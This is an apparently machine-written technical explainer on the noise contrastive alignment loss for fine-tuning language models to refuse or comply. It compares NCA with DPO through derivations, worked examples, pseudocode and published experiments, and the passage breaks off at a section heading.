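# Noise contrastive alignment as a way to train language and vision models to refuse or comply

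## What is noise contrastive alignment, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) is a loss function for fine-tuning language models on responses that people or other models have marked as better or worse. A loss function is a formula whose value falls as a model's output comes closer to what its developers want, and training adjusts the model to reduce that value. NCA raises or lowers the probability of each response relative to the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives it. Chen, He and four colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed NCA in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, which they released in February 2024 and published later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

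Noise contrastive alignment was meant to fix two shortcomings of direct preference optimization (DPO), the standard loss for preference data. DPO takes only pairs of responses, so it cannot use numerical ratings. Training with it also often makes even the better response in a pair less probable. This second problem matters when training a model to refuse dangerous requests, because the better response is then the refusal.

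### Refusal, compliance and written rules

A model complies when it does what a request asks and refuses when it declines to. Many developers publish or keep a behavioural specification, a written statement of what a model should do, decline to do, or do only under conditions. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wants its models to obey users and developers except where an instruction falls into categories that "require refusal or safe completion", a safe completion being an answer that helps only within safe limits. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can. A hard rule forbids helping someone make a bomb, while a user can override a default against abuse by asking for a mocking "roast" of himself.

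The Model Spec also contains example prompts, usually with one response that follows the rules and one that breaks them. One prompt asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved response supplies the plan, and the violation opens with ethical questions for the user to answer first. OpenAI labels the approved response "compliant", meaning that it follows the specification, so a refusal to help with a bomb is compliant too. Researchers who study refusal mostly use "compliant" to mean that the model carries out the request.

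Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model over-refuses if it won't explain how to kill a frozen computer program. This error needs its own name because a model could score perfectly on dangerous prompts by refusing everything.

OpenAI calls its specification a target and admits that its models do not fully meet it. Outside measurements also show a shortfall. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies, mainly by having a developer's own model judge adherence to that developer's document. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% adherence and GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. Newer models have replaced both. Fine-tuning on marked responses is meant to close this gap between rule and behaviour.

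### Response probabilities and training data

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_k$ its $k$-th token, $y_{<k}$ the tokens before it, and $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters. If the three tokens of a short refusal have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole refusal has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Long responses have tiny probabilities, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so when one response becomes less likely,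 others must become more likely.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to change these numbers. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the parameters to make those responses more probable. The model learns by imitating them, but nothing in the data marks a response as bad. Good responses also take expertise to write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better.

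Such judgements produce preference data, in which each prompt has a chosen response and a rejected one. For refusal, the prompt might ask for a phishing email, the chosen response might decline, and the rejected response might be the email. Scalar reward data instead give each response a numerical score, and a prompt can have any number of responses. UltraFeedback, the dataset that Chen and colleagues used for this case, has about 64,000 instructions with four responses each. Various language models wrote the responses, and GPT-4 rated them from 0 to 10. Rating four responses takes four judgements, while comparing every pair takes six. DPO cannot use the ratings, so users of such data have commonly paired the best response with a random one of the other three and discarded the remaining two responses and all the scores.

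### Reward, and the pull of the reference model

Both kinds of data stand in for a reward function $r(x,y)$, which gives a high number to a response that people want. Maximising reward alone is risky. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons: a learned reward is accurate only near the text on which developers fitted it, and a model free to chase it can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually just after supervised fine-tuning. This is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the shared goal of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), DPO and NCA is to earn reward while staying close to it:

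$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, over responses that the trained model produces. It is zero when the two models agree. Alpha determines how strongly this term penalizes departures from the reference model.

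The problem has an exact solution. The ideal model takes the reference probability of each response, multiplies it by the exponential of reward over alpha, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}}{Z(x)}$$

Suppose a reference model answers a dangerous request with harmful instructions 60% of the time, a refusal 30% of the time and an evasive remark 10% of the time. The refusal earns a reward of 1 and the other responses earn 0. With alpha at 1, the ideal model refuses 54% of the time. With alpha at 0.5 it refuses 76% of the time, and at 0.1 it nearly always refuses. The ideal model never gives a response that has zero probability under the reference model, whatever the reward.

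The difficulty is the rescaling factor, $Z(x)$. It is a sum over every response the model could give, and nobody can compute it for a real language model.

### DPO and the falling chosen likelihood

RLHF, the older route to this goal, first trains a separate model to predict reward and then uses reinforcement learning to maximise the prediction. Rafailov and colleagues removed both steps. Solving the formula above for the reward shows that any trained model already defines one, up to a constant for each prompt. This is the implicit reward:

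$$r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It is positive when the response has become more likely than it was under the reference model and negative when it has become less likely. Beta is a scaling coefficient. (Rafailov and colleagues use the one letter beta both here and for the price of departure. Chen and colleagues keep beta and alpha apart.) DPO then assumes, following the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The constant that contains $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and cancels. The loss for a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is

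$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

This formula depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards. For example, if beta is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 8, the gap is 1.3 and the loss is about 0.24. If the log-probabilities instead fall by 5 for the chosen response and 18 for the rejected one, the gap and the loss are the same, even though the chosen response is now about 150 times less likely than before training.

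Several groups have observed DPO runs in which the likelihood of the chosen responses fell. Chen and colleagues hypothesized that DPO's focus on relative rewards causes the fall. This explains why the loss permits the fall, but not why it happens in some runs and not others. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the fall likelihood displacement and traces it to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model, so that lowering the likelihood of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues derived a similarity score from those representations and trained models on slices of UltraFeedback with different scores. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell further as the score increased, and rose in the slices with low scores. Whether DPO makes chosen responses less likely therefore depends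 heavily on the training data.

Earlier explanations for the fall in the chosen response's probability were limited model capacity, the interplay of many training examples, or the supervised stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues produced the fall without any of these, using a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They call a fall benign when the probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones, such as those with the opposite meaning.

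The difference is serious for refusal. A training pair contains one harmful answer to avoid and one refusal to give. If training makes both less likely, the lost probability may go to a differently worded refusal, to nonsense, or to another harmful answer that isn't in the data. The model has then learned to avoid a particular harmful text without learning to give the intended refusal.

Razin and colleagues showed this on two models that already had some safety training, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, they drew two responses from the model and ranked refusals above non-refusals. They then trained the model with DPO solely to increase refusal. Refusal rates on the training prompts instead fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

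The set-up made this failure likely, though. Because the models already refused most of the time, over 70% of the prompts were paired with two refusals, and a separate ranking model chose the preferred one. Training on such a pair makes one refusal less likely relative to the other, much as in the "No" and "Never" experiment. When Razin and colleagues used a dataset with more distinct responses and human labels, the chosen responses became more likely and refusal did not drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores also prevented the drop. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss did too, but it raised refusal less than filtering did. DPO is therefore less risky than the headline figures suggest for a developer whose pairs each contrast a clear refusal with a clear harmful answer.

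Researchers still considered the defect a problem in 2026. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), who are not the Tsinghua group, call it a critical issue for DPO and related methods in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that, in the runs it tracked, 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. *ACPO* (2026) found a similar pattern in vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The chosen response's implicit reward rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the rejected response's fell to −25. Since +2 is above zero, the chosen responses had lost part of their early gain but were still above their starting point. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which added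 a supervised term to its DPO loss, found little decline.

### Learning a distribution by comparison with noise

The Tsinghua group used a method that is older than modern language models. Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced it in a conference paper, *Noise-contrastive estimation* (2010), and gave the full theory in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012). They wanted to learn probability distributions whose rescaling constant, the counterpart of $Z(x)$, is impractical to compute, so they trained a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise drawn from a known distribution.

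To see how the method works, suppose we roll a loaded die and a fair die equally often, mix up the results, and train a classifier to predict which die produced each roll. If the classifier gives a six a 75% chance of having come from the loaded die, then sixes are three times as common on the loaded die as on the fair one, so the loaded die shows a six 3 × 1/6, or half, of the time. The classifier gives each other face a 37.5% chance, which works out to a probability of one in ten on the loaded die. The six probabilities add up to one, even though the training didn't require them to. Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that this holds in general, given unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier.

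The proof requires that the noise be able to produce every outcome the data can. If the fair die had no six, comparing the two dice couldn't show how often the loaded die lands on six. Gutmann and Hyvärinen also advise choosing noise that resembles the data, because a classifier that can easily tell the two apart learns little about the data's structure.

In Chen and colleagues' method, NCA, a classifier judges whether a single response came from the ideal model $\pi^*$ or the reference model. Nobody can draw samples from the ideal model, so NCA uses reward or preference labels to weight the responses in the dataset. It measures each response against the reference model separately, so a chosen response that drops below its reference probability raises the loss no matter how far the rejected one has fallen. InfoNCA, another loss in the same paper, compares the responses to a prompt with each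 other and includes DPO as a special case. Chen and colleagues' conference slide lists the falling likelihood of chosen responses as the first thing their framework addresses, ahead of scalar rewards. They did not aim to teach refusal, and their experiments measured general instruction-following, reasoning, coding and mathematics.

The "noise" in the name is the reference model's output, not corrupted text, mislabelled preferences or random changes to the training data. In the derivation, the dataset's responses are sampled from the reference model. UltraFeedback's responses came from a range of other models, so in that experiment they only approximated this noise.

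## How does the objective work, step by step?

NCA trains a language model by training a classifier to tell which of two models wrote a response. The response is equally likely to come from the ideal model $\pi^*$ or the reference model. The classifier sees the prompt and a single response and estimates the probability that the response came from $\pi^*$. Chen and colleagues build this classifier out of the language model itself, so training the classifier also trains the model.

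### The right answer to the game

Bayes' rule gives the best possible estimate. Since the coin is fair, the probability that a response came from the ideal model is the ideal model's share of the two probabilities:

$$p(\text{ideal}\mid x,y)=\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}}{e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}+Z(x)}$$

The second form comes from inserting the formula for $\pi^*$ and cancelling the reference probability.

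In the earlier example, the reference model refuses a dangerous request 30% of the time and gives harmful instructions 60% of the time, while the ideal model at an alpha of 1 refuses 54% of the time and gives the instructions 40% of the time. The probability that a response in the game came from the ideal model is therefore 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.30) = 0.64 for a refusal and 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.40 for the harmful instructions.

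Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ for a real model, so the classifier puts the trained model in its place:

$$p_\theta(\text{ideal}\mid x,y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

The log ratio inside the sigmoid is the implicit reward $r_\theta$ with beta set to 1. When training starts, the two models are identical, so every log ratio is zero and the classifier outputs 0.50 for every response. The classifier's only parameters are those of the language model, so its estimate for refusals can rise from 0.50 to the correct 0.64 only if the model's probability of refusing rises from 30% to 54%.

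### From the game to a loss for scored responses

The usual way to train a classifier is to penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the true source. Averaged over both kinds of response, and without a constant factor of one half, the penalty is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\log\sigma(r_\theta(x,y))\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\log\sigma(-r_\theta(x,y))$$

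The first average requires samples from the ideal model, which nobody has. But the ideal model's probability for a response is the reference probability times $e^{r/\alpha}/Z$. An average over the ideal model's responses is therefore equal to an average over the reference model's responses in which each one counts $e^{r/\alpha}/Z$ times. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It leaves a loss that needs only reference samples and their rewards (written here without the arguments $x$ and $y$):

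$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\frac{e^{r/\alpha}}{Z}\log\sigma(r_\theta)\Big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\sigma(-r_\theta)\big]$$

The factor $Z(x)$ is still there, but it is the average of $e^{r/\alpha}$ over the reference model's responses. With $K$ scored responses to a prompt, $\frac{1}{K}\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}$ is an estimate of it. (Chen and colleagues omit the $1/K$ where they introduce this estimate for NCA, but their final loss requires it.) Substituting the estimate gives the NCA loss for one prompt:

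$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\log\sigma(u_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\sigma(-u_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, and $u_i$ is its implicit reward, which in practice includes beta. The weights $w_i$ add up to one, and a response with a higher score gets a larger weight. The first term falls when a response becomes more likely, in proportion to its weight, while the second falls when a response becomes less likely and applies equally to all $K$ responses.

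Alpha determines how unevenly the weights are distributed. If two responses score 8 and 7, an alpha of 1 gives the better one a weight of 0.73, and an alpha of 3.33 gives it 0.57. Chen and colleagues tried alphas from 0.01 to 3.33 and used 0.01 by default. With that default, a response rated half a point higher than another on UltraFeedback's original scale of 0 to 10 gets $e^{50}$ times as much weight, so nearly all the weight goes to the top response unless several tie. If the ratings enter the loss on that scale, as the published pseudocode suggests, the default run makes little use of the size of the rating gaps. It still uses the lower-rated responses, because the second term makes each of them less likely.

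### The loss for a chosen and a rejected response

Most refusal data consist of pairs without scores. To handle them, Chen and colleagues set $K$ to 2 and let alpha approach zero, so that the chosen response has a weight of 1 and the rejected response has a weight of 0. Writing $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the two implicit rewards, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma(r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_l)$$

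The first term makes the chosen response more likely, and the third makes the rejected response less likely. The middle term works against the first. It is there because the reference model could also have written the chosen response, and a classifier certain that it hadn't would sometimes be wrong.

NCA's loss starts at 1.386, when both implicit rewards are zero, and can't go below 0.955. DPO's loss starts at 0.693 and can approach zero, so a higher loss for NCA doesn't show that it is training worse than DPO.

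### InfoNCA and its link to DPO

InfoNCA comes from a different game. The classifier now sees $K$ responses to the same prompt, of which one came from the ideal model and the others came from the reference model, and it must pick out the first. The chance that response $i$ is the one from the ideal model is proportional to $\pi^*(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$, which is $e^{r_i/\alpha}/Z(x)$. All the candidates share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels, and the correct probabilities are the weights $w_i$. The loss compares them with the probabilities that the model's implicit rewards imply:

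$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_i\log\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

With two responses and alpha near zero, only the chosen response keeps any weight:

$$-\log\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

This is the DPO loss. Chen and colleagues reach it from a classification problem, without the Bradley–Terry assumption that Rafailov and colleagues used.

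Adding the same number to every implicit reward leaves the InfoNCA loss unchanged, because the number cancels in the fraction. It does change the NCA loss, which applies a separate sigmoid to each response. At NCA's theoretical optimum, the implicit reward is $r(x,y)/\alpha-\log Z(x)$. This is never negative for the best possible response, because $Z(x)$ is an average of $e^{r/\alpha}$ and an average cannot exceed the largest value. The best response therefore ends up at least as likely as it was under the reference model. At InfoNCA's optimum, the implicit reward is $r(x,y)/\alpha+C(x)$, where $C(x)$ can be any number, and Chen and colleagues list the same property as "not guaranteed" for InfoNCA.

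The freedom in $C(x)$ matters only because training data are sparse. If a model matched the InfoNCA optimum on every possible response, its probabilities would have to add up to one, which requires $C(x)=-\log Z(x)$ when beta is 1. InfoNCA and NCA would then produce the same model. But a real dataset contains two or four responses per prompt, so training can lower the probability of all of them together, and the loss doesn't depend on where that probability goes.

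### How strongly each response moves

The derivative of the loss with respect to a response's implicit reward shows which way training moves that response and how hard. For NCA with $K$ responses it is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}}{\partial u_i}=\Big(w_i+\frac1K\Big)\sigma(u_i)-w_i$$

Training moves against the derivative, so a response becomes more likely when its derivative is negative. At the start, the sigmoid equals $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$, so the derivative is $\tfrac12(1/K-w_i)$. Responses with more than an equal share of the weight therefore become more likely, and those with less become less likely.

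For a pair, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}}{\partial r_w}=\tfrac32\,\sigma(r_w)-1,\qquad\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}}{\partial r_l}=\tfrac12\,\sigma(r_l)$$

At the start, the loss gradients are −1/4 for the chosen response and +1/4 for the rejected one, which push the chosen response's likelihood up and the rejected one's down with equal strength. The upward push vanishes when $\sigma(r_w)=\tfrac23$, or $r_w=\ln 2\approx0.69$. Above that value, the push reverses and lowers the chosen response's likelihood. If the chosen response becomes much less likely than it was at the start, the upward push grows towards 1. The push on the rejected response is always downward, but it weakens as that response becomes less likely.

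The same calculation for $K$ responses gives each a target of $\ln(K w_i)$. With four responses and weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the targets are 0.88, 0, −0.92 and −1.61. The second response, with a quarter of the weight, should stay as likely as before. If one response has all the weight, its target is $\ln 4$, or 1.39, and the other three have no lower limit.

DPO's derivatives are always equal in size and opposite in sign, with $-\sigma(r_l-r_w)$ for the chosen response and $+\sigma(r_l-r_w)$ for the rejected one. At the start they are −1/2 and +1/2, twice NCA's, so the first training step under NCA points in the same direction as the first step under DPO. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale each step, which removes most of the difference in size.

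NCA therefore can't stop the chosen response's likelihood from starting to fall. Razin and colleagues traced the fall to pairs of responses that the model represents similarly, and on the first step such a pair affects the NCA and DPO losses in the same way. NCA starts to differ once the chosen response has lost probability, because its upward push then strengthens while DPO's still depends only on the gap. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) makes the related point that a response may not move in the direction a loss pushes it, because all responses share one network.

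### A refusal pair in numbers

Suppose a prompt asks for a phishing email. The chosen response is a short refusal with a log-probability of −14 under the reference model, and the rejected response is a short harmful email with a log-probability of −30. After some training the refusal is at −12 and the email at −33. With beta at 0.1 the implicit rewards are

$$r_w=0.1\times(-12+14)=0.2,\qquad r_l=0.1\times(-33+30)=-0.3$$

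The gap is 0.5, so the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5)=0.474$. The three terms of the NCA loss are 0.598, 0.399 and 0.277, for a total of 1.274.

If both current log-probabilities fall by 10, the refusal's log-probability becomes −22, and the refusal is about 3,000 times less likely than it was before training.

| | Refusal at −12, email at −33 | Refusal at −22, email at −43 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward of the refusal | 0.2 | −0.8 |
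| Implicit reward of the email | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| DPO loss | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| NCA loss | 1.274 | 1.477 |
| DPO's upward push on the refusal | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| NCA's upward push on the refusal | 0.175 | 0.535 |
| NCA's downward push on the email | 0.213 | 0.107 |

DPO's figures do not change, but NCA's loss rises by 0.2, its upward push on the refusal becomes three times as strong, and its downward push on the email becomes half as strong. An NCA run that reached the second state would mostly push the refusal's probability back up.

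NCA still lets a lower loss on one response offset a higher loss on the other, but only up to a limit, which DPO does not have. The term for the email contributes 0.347 to the loss at the start of training and can shrink to zero, so the loss on the refusal can rise by up to 0.347 without pushing the total above its starting value. That allows the refusal's implicit reward to fall to about −0.85, which at a beta of 0.1 is a drop of 8.5 in log-probability.

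### The loss in code

The pairwise loss takes a few lines. The inputs are the log-probabilities of the complete responses, summed over their tokens, under the trained model and the reference model:

```
r_chosen   = beta * (logp_model(chosen)   - logp_ref(chosen))
r_rejected = beta * (logp_model(rejected) - logp_ref(rejected))

loss = - log_sigmoid(r_chosen)
       - 0.5 * log_sigmoid(-r_chosen)
       - 0.5 * log_sigmoid(-r_rejected)
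```

The program averages this over a batch of pairs and updates only the trained model. For $K$ scored responses, it computes the weights and sums over the responses:

```
w = softmax(scores / alpha)
r = beta * (logp_model(responses) - logp_ref(responses))

loss = - sum(w * log_sigmoid(r)) - mean(log_sigmoid(-r))
```

The reference log-probabilities are essential. Chen and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on MT-bench, a set of questions that GPT-4 grades out of ten. When they removed the reference log-probabilities from the implicit reward, so that it measured plain likelihood, the model's score dropped from 7.52 to 5.82, below the 6.45 it had scored before any preference training. Its divergence from the reference model rose from 0.39 to 3.32. Replacing the reference with a supervised fine-tuning term raised the score only to 6.88. InfoNCA showed the same pattern.

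Few developers need to write this code themselves, because Hugging Face's open-source library TRL includes pairwise NCA in its DPO training tool. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* guide, a developer selects it by setting `loss_type` to `"nca_pair"`. The tool expects one chosen and one rejected response per prompt, so scored data with more than two responses per prompt needs a custom loss. During training, the tool records the average implicit reward of the chosen responses as `rewards/chosen`. A negative value is a warning that their likelihood is falling.

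The guide gives 0.1 as the default beta. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also has a recipe for reproducing the NCA paper, with a beta of 0.01, a learning rate of 5e-6 and a batch size of 32. Someone who switches to the NCA loss but keeps the default beta therefore trains with ten times the recipe's beta. The recipe uses Chen and colleagues' settings for UltraFeedback. For their experiments on pairs of reasoning answers, they used a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5e-7.

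### What beta changes

The upward push on a chosen response stops at an implicit reward of $\ln 2$. Since the implicit reward is beta times the change in log-probability, the largest gain is

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)=\frac{\ln 2}{\beta}$$

At a beta of 1, the chosen response can at most double in probability. At 0.1, it can gain 6.9 nats (a nat is one unit of natural log-probability), which makes it 1,024 times more likely. The log-probability of the refusal in the example would stop rising near −7.1, taking its probability from about one in 1.2 million to one in 1,200. These figures are for one exact wording, and other refusals may also become more likely.

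At a beta of 0.01, the limit is 69 nats. The refusal's log-probability started at −14 and cannot exceed zero, so it could gain at most 14 nats and would never reach the limit. Even if the model gave this refusal with certainty, the implicit reward would be only 0.14, and the loss would still push its log-probability up with a force of 0.20. The limit can still apply to long responses. A response with a log-probability of −200 under the reference model would stop rising at about −131.

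The limit applies to the whole response, so it allows less change per token in long responses than in short ones. At a beta of 0.1, the limit of 6.9 nats allows the probability of each token to double on average in a ten-token refusal, but to rise by only about 3.5% in a 200-token answer. In datasets that mix short refusals with long helpful answers, NCA therefore stops reinforcing the long answers after a much smaller change in each token. This effect follows from the formula, but Chen and colleagues do not examine it.

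A small beta also makes NCA react less to falling likelihood. Suppose the log-likelihood of the chosen response has fallen by 10 nats since training began, and that of the rejected response by 13. At a beta of 0.1, NCA pushes the chosen response up 5.6 times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. At 0.01 the ratio is only 1.2, because both implicit rewards are still close to zero, where NCA behaves much like DPO.

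An experiment by Vu and colleagues shows how this works over a full training run. They trained CosyVoice, a 300-million-parameter text-to-speech model that generates speech as a sequence of tokens. The chosen responses were recordings of people, and the rejected ones were the model's own speech. They compared NCA with DPO and with APO-zero, a loss that treats each response separately, as NCA does, but never pushes the chosen response's probability back down. They measured the word error rate (the percentage of words that a speech recogniser got wrong) and the average change in log-probability per token on two fixed sets, one of human recordings and one of the original model's outputs.

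| Loss | Beta | Word error rate | Change on human recordings | Change on the model's own speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 3.87% | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 4.59% | −0.348 | −1.448 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 29.78% | −3.473 | −22.301 |
| APO-zero | 0.1 | 3.73% | +0.083 | −0.516 |
| APO-zero | 0.01 | 3.77% | +0.056 | −9.243 |
| NCA | 0.1 | 3.76% | +0.033 | −0.420 |
| NCA | 0.01 | 3.67% | +0.061 | −7.078 |

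Reducing beta made DPO far worse. Its push fades only as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, and at a tenth of the beta, it takes ten times as many nats to produce the same gap. Training therefore kept making the model's own speech less likely, and the human recordings became less likely too. Under NCA, the smaller beta also made the model's own speech much less likely, but not the human recordings. NCA's resistance is weak at first, but it was evidently enough here because the implicit rewards moved far from zero during training.

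APO-zero was almost as stable as NCA, so the stability probably comes from treating each response separately rather than from the limit at $\ln 2$. The limit may still have reduced NCA's gains on human recordings, which were less than half of APO-zero's at a beta of 0.1 but about the same at 0.01, where the limit is ten times looser. Over 200 tokens, a gain of 0.033 per token adds up to 6.6 nats, just under the limit of 6.9 at a beta of 0.1.

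These are single runs of one speech model at two values of beta, so the small differences between NCA and APO-zero could be chance. In the same study, a falling chosen likelihood wasn't always harmful. When a stronger speech model supplied the chosen responses, DPO at a beta of 0.1 reduced the word error rate from 3.87% to 3.27%, even though the log-likelihood of the chosen-type sequences fell by 0.318 nats per token. NCA made those sequences more likely but reduced the error rate only to 3.62%.

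### Where the convergence proof stops applying

Chen and colleagues prove that the NCA loss is lowest when the trained model equals the ideal model, given unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution. The proof also assumes that the training responses come from the reference model and that beta is 1, but their main experiments meet neither of these last two conditions. They do not work out the consequences of this mismatch, but these follow from the definitions.

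The first assumption enters through $Z(x)$, which is an average over the reference model's responses. If other models write the responses, the estimate converges to a different average, and if those responses are better than the reference model's, every target ends up too low. Suppose that in the example with three kinds of response, the training data come from more cautious models, which refuse 80% of the time instead of 30%. The estimate of $Z$ rises from 1.52 to 2.37, which lowers the target for the refusal's implicit reward from 0.58 to 0.14 and the target for the other responses from −0.42 to −0.86. The gaps between responses are still correct, but every target is 0.45 too low. At a beta of 1, a model that met all the targets would refuse 34% of the time and give the other responses 29% of the time, leaving 36% of its probability unaccounted for. No model can do that, so training settles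 on a compromise.

A developer can meet this assumption by sampling several responses per prompt from the reference model and having people or another model score them. That works poorly when the reference model rarely refuses. If it refuses a dangerous request 1% of the time, only about 4% of four-sample sets contain a refusal, and the other sets have none to reinforce. The developer then needs refusals from another source, which violates the assumption. For pairs with hard labels, the target for the chosen response is still $\ln 2$, but it no longer has the meaning the derivation gave it.

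The second assumption concerns the definition of the model. The proof sets $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_\theta}$. The code sets $r_\theta$ to beta times the log ratio, which is the same as $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_\theta/\beta}$. The two agree only when beta is 1. To see what happens at smaller values, write $\rho(y)=\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which the ideal model changes the probability of each response. The stated optimum is $r_\theta=\log\rho$, so the code would need the model to be $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\rho^{1/\beta}$. Adding up its probabilities gives

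$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\rho(y)^{1/\beta}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\rho^{1/\beta}\big]\;\ge\;\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\rho]\big)^{1/\beta}=1$$

This is Jensen's inequality. When beta is below 1, $\rho^{1/\beta}$ curves upwards, so its average under the reference model is at least its value at the average of $\rho$. The average of $\rho$ is 1, because it is the sum of the ideal model's probabilities, so the average of $\rho^{1/\beta}$ is at least 1. The two are equal only if $\rho$ is 1 for every response, in which case the ideal model is the reference model and there is nothing to learn. Otherwise the required probabilities add up to more than 1, and no language model can reach the stated optimum. In the three-response example they add up to 1.27 at a beta of 0.5 and to about 103 at a beta of 0.1.

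A model trained this way differs from the ideal model for the chosen alpha. In that example, minimising the exact NCA loss at a beta of 0.1, over models whose probabilities add up to one, gives a model that refuses about 99% of the time, while the ideal model refuses 54% of the time. InfoNCA also moves further than alpha alone suggests, but predictably. Its free constant $C(x)$ absorbs the rescaling, so it can always reach its optimum, which is the ideal model for a temperature of alpha times beta. In the example, that model refuses 99.99% of the time.

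For refusal training, a sharper result than the theory prescribes may be desirable on dangerous prompts but not on borderline ones, where the scores were meant to express doubt. Once beta is below 1, a developer also can't interpret alpha as the penalty for departing from the reference model. The claim that NCA converges on the ideal model depends on this part of the proof, so at commonly used betas the case for NCA rests on experiments. The pushes on individual responses and the limit at $\ln 2$ still hold, because they come directly from the loss as the code computes it.

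## What did it do to general ability in tests outside safety?

In most published tests, models scored higher on general ability after NCA than before preference training, and the few drops were small. NCA did much better than DPO on reasoning in the original 2024 experiments, but when later researchers tuned both losses, DPO did better on open-ended instructions and NCA had no clear advantage in mathematics. The language models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

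### Following instructions

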